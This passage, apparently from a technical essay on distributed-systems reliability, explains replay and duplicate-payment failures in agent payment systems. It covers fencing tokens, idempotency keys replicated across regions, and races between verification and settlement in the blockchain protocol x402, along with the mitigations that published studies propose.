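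In TLS, if a client's clock runs fast, its opening message can appear to come from the future. The server rejects the early data but completes the connection, and the client sends its request again. Once the server's clock reaches the time the original message appeared to be sent, an attacker can replay that message, and the server may accept it because it now looks fresh.

### Paused workers

A durable execution system can replace a worker that is still running. Temporal can do this when a worker is slow. DBOS's *Concurrent Executions* explains that it can also happen while a new version is being released, and that both workers may then run the same workflow. Jepsen found that Orkes Conductor, another workflow system, ran tasks concurrently more often than expected. It also found three more serious errors, all fixed in version 5.5.6: Conductor could abandon workflows it had accepted, lose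 them, or mark them complete without running them.

Engineers use fencing tokens to stop a replaced worker. Despite the name, a fencing token grants no permission. It is a number that increases each time a new worker takes over:

1. Worker A takes charge of the transfer and receives the number 7. Its machine then freezes.
2. The system gives the work to worker B with the number 8.
3. B sends the transfer with the number 8. The bank carries it out and remembers 8 as the highest number so far.
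4. A's machine recovers, and A sends the transfer with the number 7. The bank refuses because 7 is lower than 8.

A lock or lease without such a number wouldn't help, because A can't check its lease and send a payment in one indivisible step and could freeze between the two. The bank must also check the number itself, and few outside services offer this.

Fencing still allows a duplicate if A sends the transfer just before its machine freezes. The bank pays when it receives number 7 and again when it receives number 8, because the numbers arrived in order. Only a shared idempotency key prevents this. Fencing is more useful for protecting the ledger, where it stops an old worker from overwriting its replacement's changes.

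### A strict token store with a loose key store

CapLease assumes a ledger that behaves like a single up-to-date store. Suppose the bank provides one, but keeps its idempotency keys in two regions that copy records to each other in the background:

1. The ledger reserves the only use of the approval, and the executor sends the transfer to East with key k.
2. East records k and moves $500.
3. East's network connection fails. The acknowledgement doesn't reach the executor, and the record of k doesn't reach West.
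4. The executor retries with the same key, as it should, and the network sends the request to West.
5. West has no record of k and moves another $500.

The ledger issued one use and admitted one call, but the user has paid twice. An 80-millisecond delay alone would rarely cause this, since a retry usually comes seconds later. But one fault can both hide the acknowledgement and stop the copying, so West is most likely to lack the key when a retry arrives. Amazon's region-limited client tokens, described earlier, can fail in the same way even without a delay.

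| Token store | Key store | Result when requests reach both regions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | One payment |
| Strict | Loose | A retry can pay again |
| Loose | Strict | Two calls may pass, but only one pays if both carry the same key |
| Loose | Loose | Two payments |

In the third row, a strict key store makes up for a loose token store. This works only if the bank calculates the key from the authorisation record. If the caller could choose the key, a thief could send z1 to each region with a different key. A company that can maintain strict agreement in only one place should probably choose the key store, because it is closest to the payment.

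The bank can meet this requirement by giving each customer's account a home region and storing the keys there with the balance. One transaction can then check the key and move the money. Letting two regions reduce a balance independently is unsafe anyway, since the customer could spend the same $500 in both.

### x402 and payments on a blockchain

x402 is a payment system for agents that puts a record of used permissions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The company Coinbase released it in May 2025, and Ling and colleagues put its total at about 130 million transactions a year later. An agent buying a weather forecast for one cent would use it like this:

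1. The agent asks a server for the forecast. The server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
2. The agent signs a payment and sends its request again with the payment attached.
3. The server asks a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain, to verify the signature and the agent's balance.
4. The facilitator settles the payment by submitting it to the blockchain.
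5. The server sends the forecast.

Most of these payments use the digital dollar USDC. On blockchains related to Ethereum, they also use a draft standard called EIP-3009 or ERC-3009, which Kim, Britz and Knott proposed in 2020 so that someone else could submit a payment that the payer had signed. The signed message resembles z1 and contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the start and end times of its validity, and a nonce. In the code in *ERC-3009*, the nonce is a random 32-byte value, and anyone can query the contract, the program that holds the balances, to check whether a payer's nonce has been used.

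The contract marks the nonce as used and moves the money in one transaction. The computers that run the blockchain agree on the order of all transactions, so if two facilitators submit the same payment, one submission succeeds and the other fails. Guerraoui and colleagues' result suggests that payments from an account with one owner don't need this much agreement, but blockchains normally provide it for all transactions.

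Nonce records never expire, which avoids the problems of caches and clocks but uses up storage. In *ERC-8248*, BrianBland points out that each payment takes one permanent storage slot, and proposes numbered sequences instead. All payments from one payer to one seller could then share a slot that holds the latest number, much as Birrell and Nelson's system recorded each caller's latest call.

### The gap between verification and settlement

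The blockchain prevents a second payment, but it doesn't control how often the server sends the forecast. Verification takes milliseconds and settlement usually takes seconds. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) points out that the verification step doesn't reserve the nonce. An agent can therefore attach one payment to many simultaneous requests, and every check will find the nonce unused.

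In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent 50 copies of one payment to their own server, which kept no record of used payments, and got 50 responses. They then sent 1,000 copies at once to a public test service. In the worst round, the service returned 248 responses but received only one payment.

Ling and colleagues found a much smaller problem when they tested Coinbase's own facilitator with real money. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, and in 6 per cent of rounds the server delivered twice for one payment. The rate depends on the server's software as well as the facilitator. Li, Wang and Wang tested two outside software kits, one of which sent the response before it settled the payment. The other had a fast mode that settled in the background and a careful mode that settled first. In the careful mode, 50 copies bought only one response.

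Ling and colleagues recommend adding a "pending" state between unused and used, as in CapLease. The facilitator atomically marks the nonce as pending before it tells the server that the payment is valid, and refuses every other request with that nonce. Li, Wang and Wang suggest that the server reserve the payment together with the item it is for. This also stops a payment for one item from buying another at the same price, which is otherwise possible because the signature covers the price and recipient but not the item. Such substitutions succeeded in all 100 trials by Ling and colleagues.

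The server should keep each reservation for longer than 2*W* seconds, where *W* is the largest difference it allows between a payment's timestamp and its own clock. Li, Wang and Wang prove that replays fail while the reservation lasts, but their rule only requires it to last longer than *W*. As with the future-dated tokens described earlier, a payment dated *W* seconds ahead stays acceptable for 2*W* seconds after its first use.

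The same race takes a different form on Solana, another blockchain. According to x402's documentation, Solana's servers report success each time someone submits the same payment, although the network processes it only once. A facilitator could therefore tell several sellers' servers, or one server several times, that it had settled the payment. x402's software now keeps a record of recent payments in memory. Coinbase sets the time limit for these records at 120 seconds, about twice as long as Solana accepts such a payment.

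If a facilitator runs on two machines with separate memories, each could report success once for the same payment, just as East and West each accepted z1. Figment's facilitator appears to share its reservations, because one of its error codes means another replica has already reserved the payment. A restart would also erase a record held only in memory. x402's documentation tells sellers to use durable storage for a newer feature that collects several small payments before settling them.

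### Settlement that comes undone or arrives late

Even a settled payment can disappear shortly after it enters a blockchain, because the network sometimes replaces its latest blocks. Li, Wang and Wang simulated a 5 per cent chance of this. When the server delivered without waiting for further blocks, up to 5.18 per cent of deliveries went unpaid. Waiting for more blocks made such losses too rare to measure, but the longest wait was about 25 seconds. For Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, they recommend waiting at least 3 blocks for items under a dollar and 12 for items over ten dollars.

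An agent can also pay and receive nothing if someone else submits its signed payment first. x402 uses an EIP-3009 function that lets anyone with a copy of the signed payment submit it. Li, Wang and Wang did this on a test network before the facilitator could. The recipient still got the money, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the nonce had already been used, and the server refused to deliver. EIP-3009 has another function that only the recipient can call, and Ling and colleagues note that the standard recommends it when another contract handles the payment.

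The problem of lost acknowledgements also occurs here. A facilitator may stop waiting and report that settlement failed while the payment is still on its way to the blockchain. If the payment then goes through, the seller has the money but no record of a sale. An agent that receives the failure message may sign a second payment for the same forecast. That payment has a new nonce, so the contract accepts it, and the agent pays twice. To avoid this, the agent should resend the original signed payment, or look up its nonce and wait until the payment has gone through or expired.
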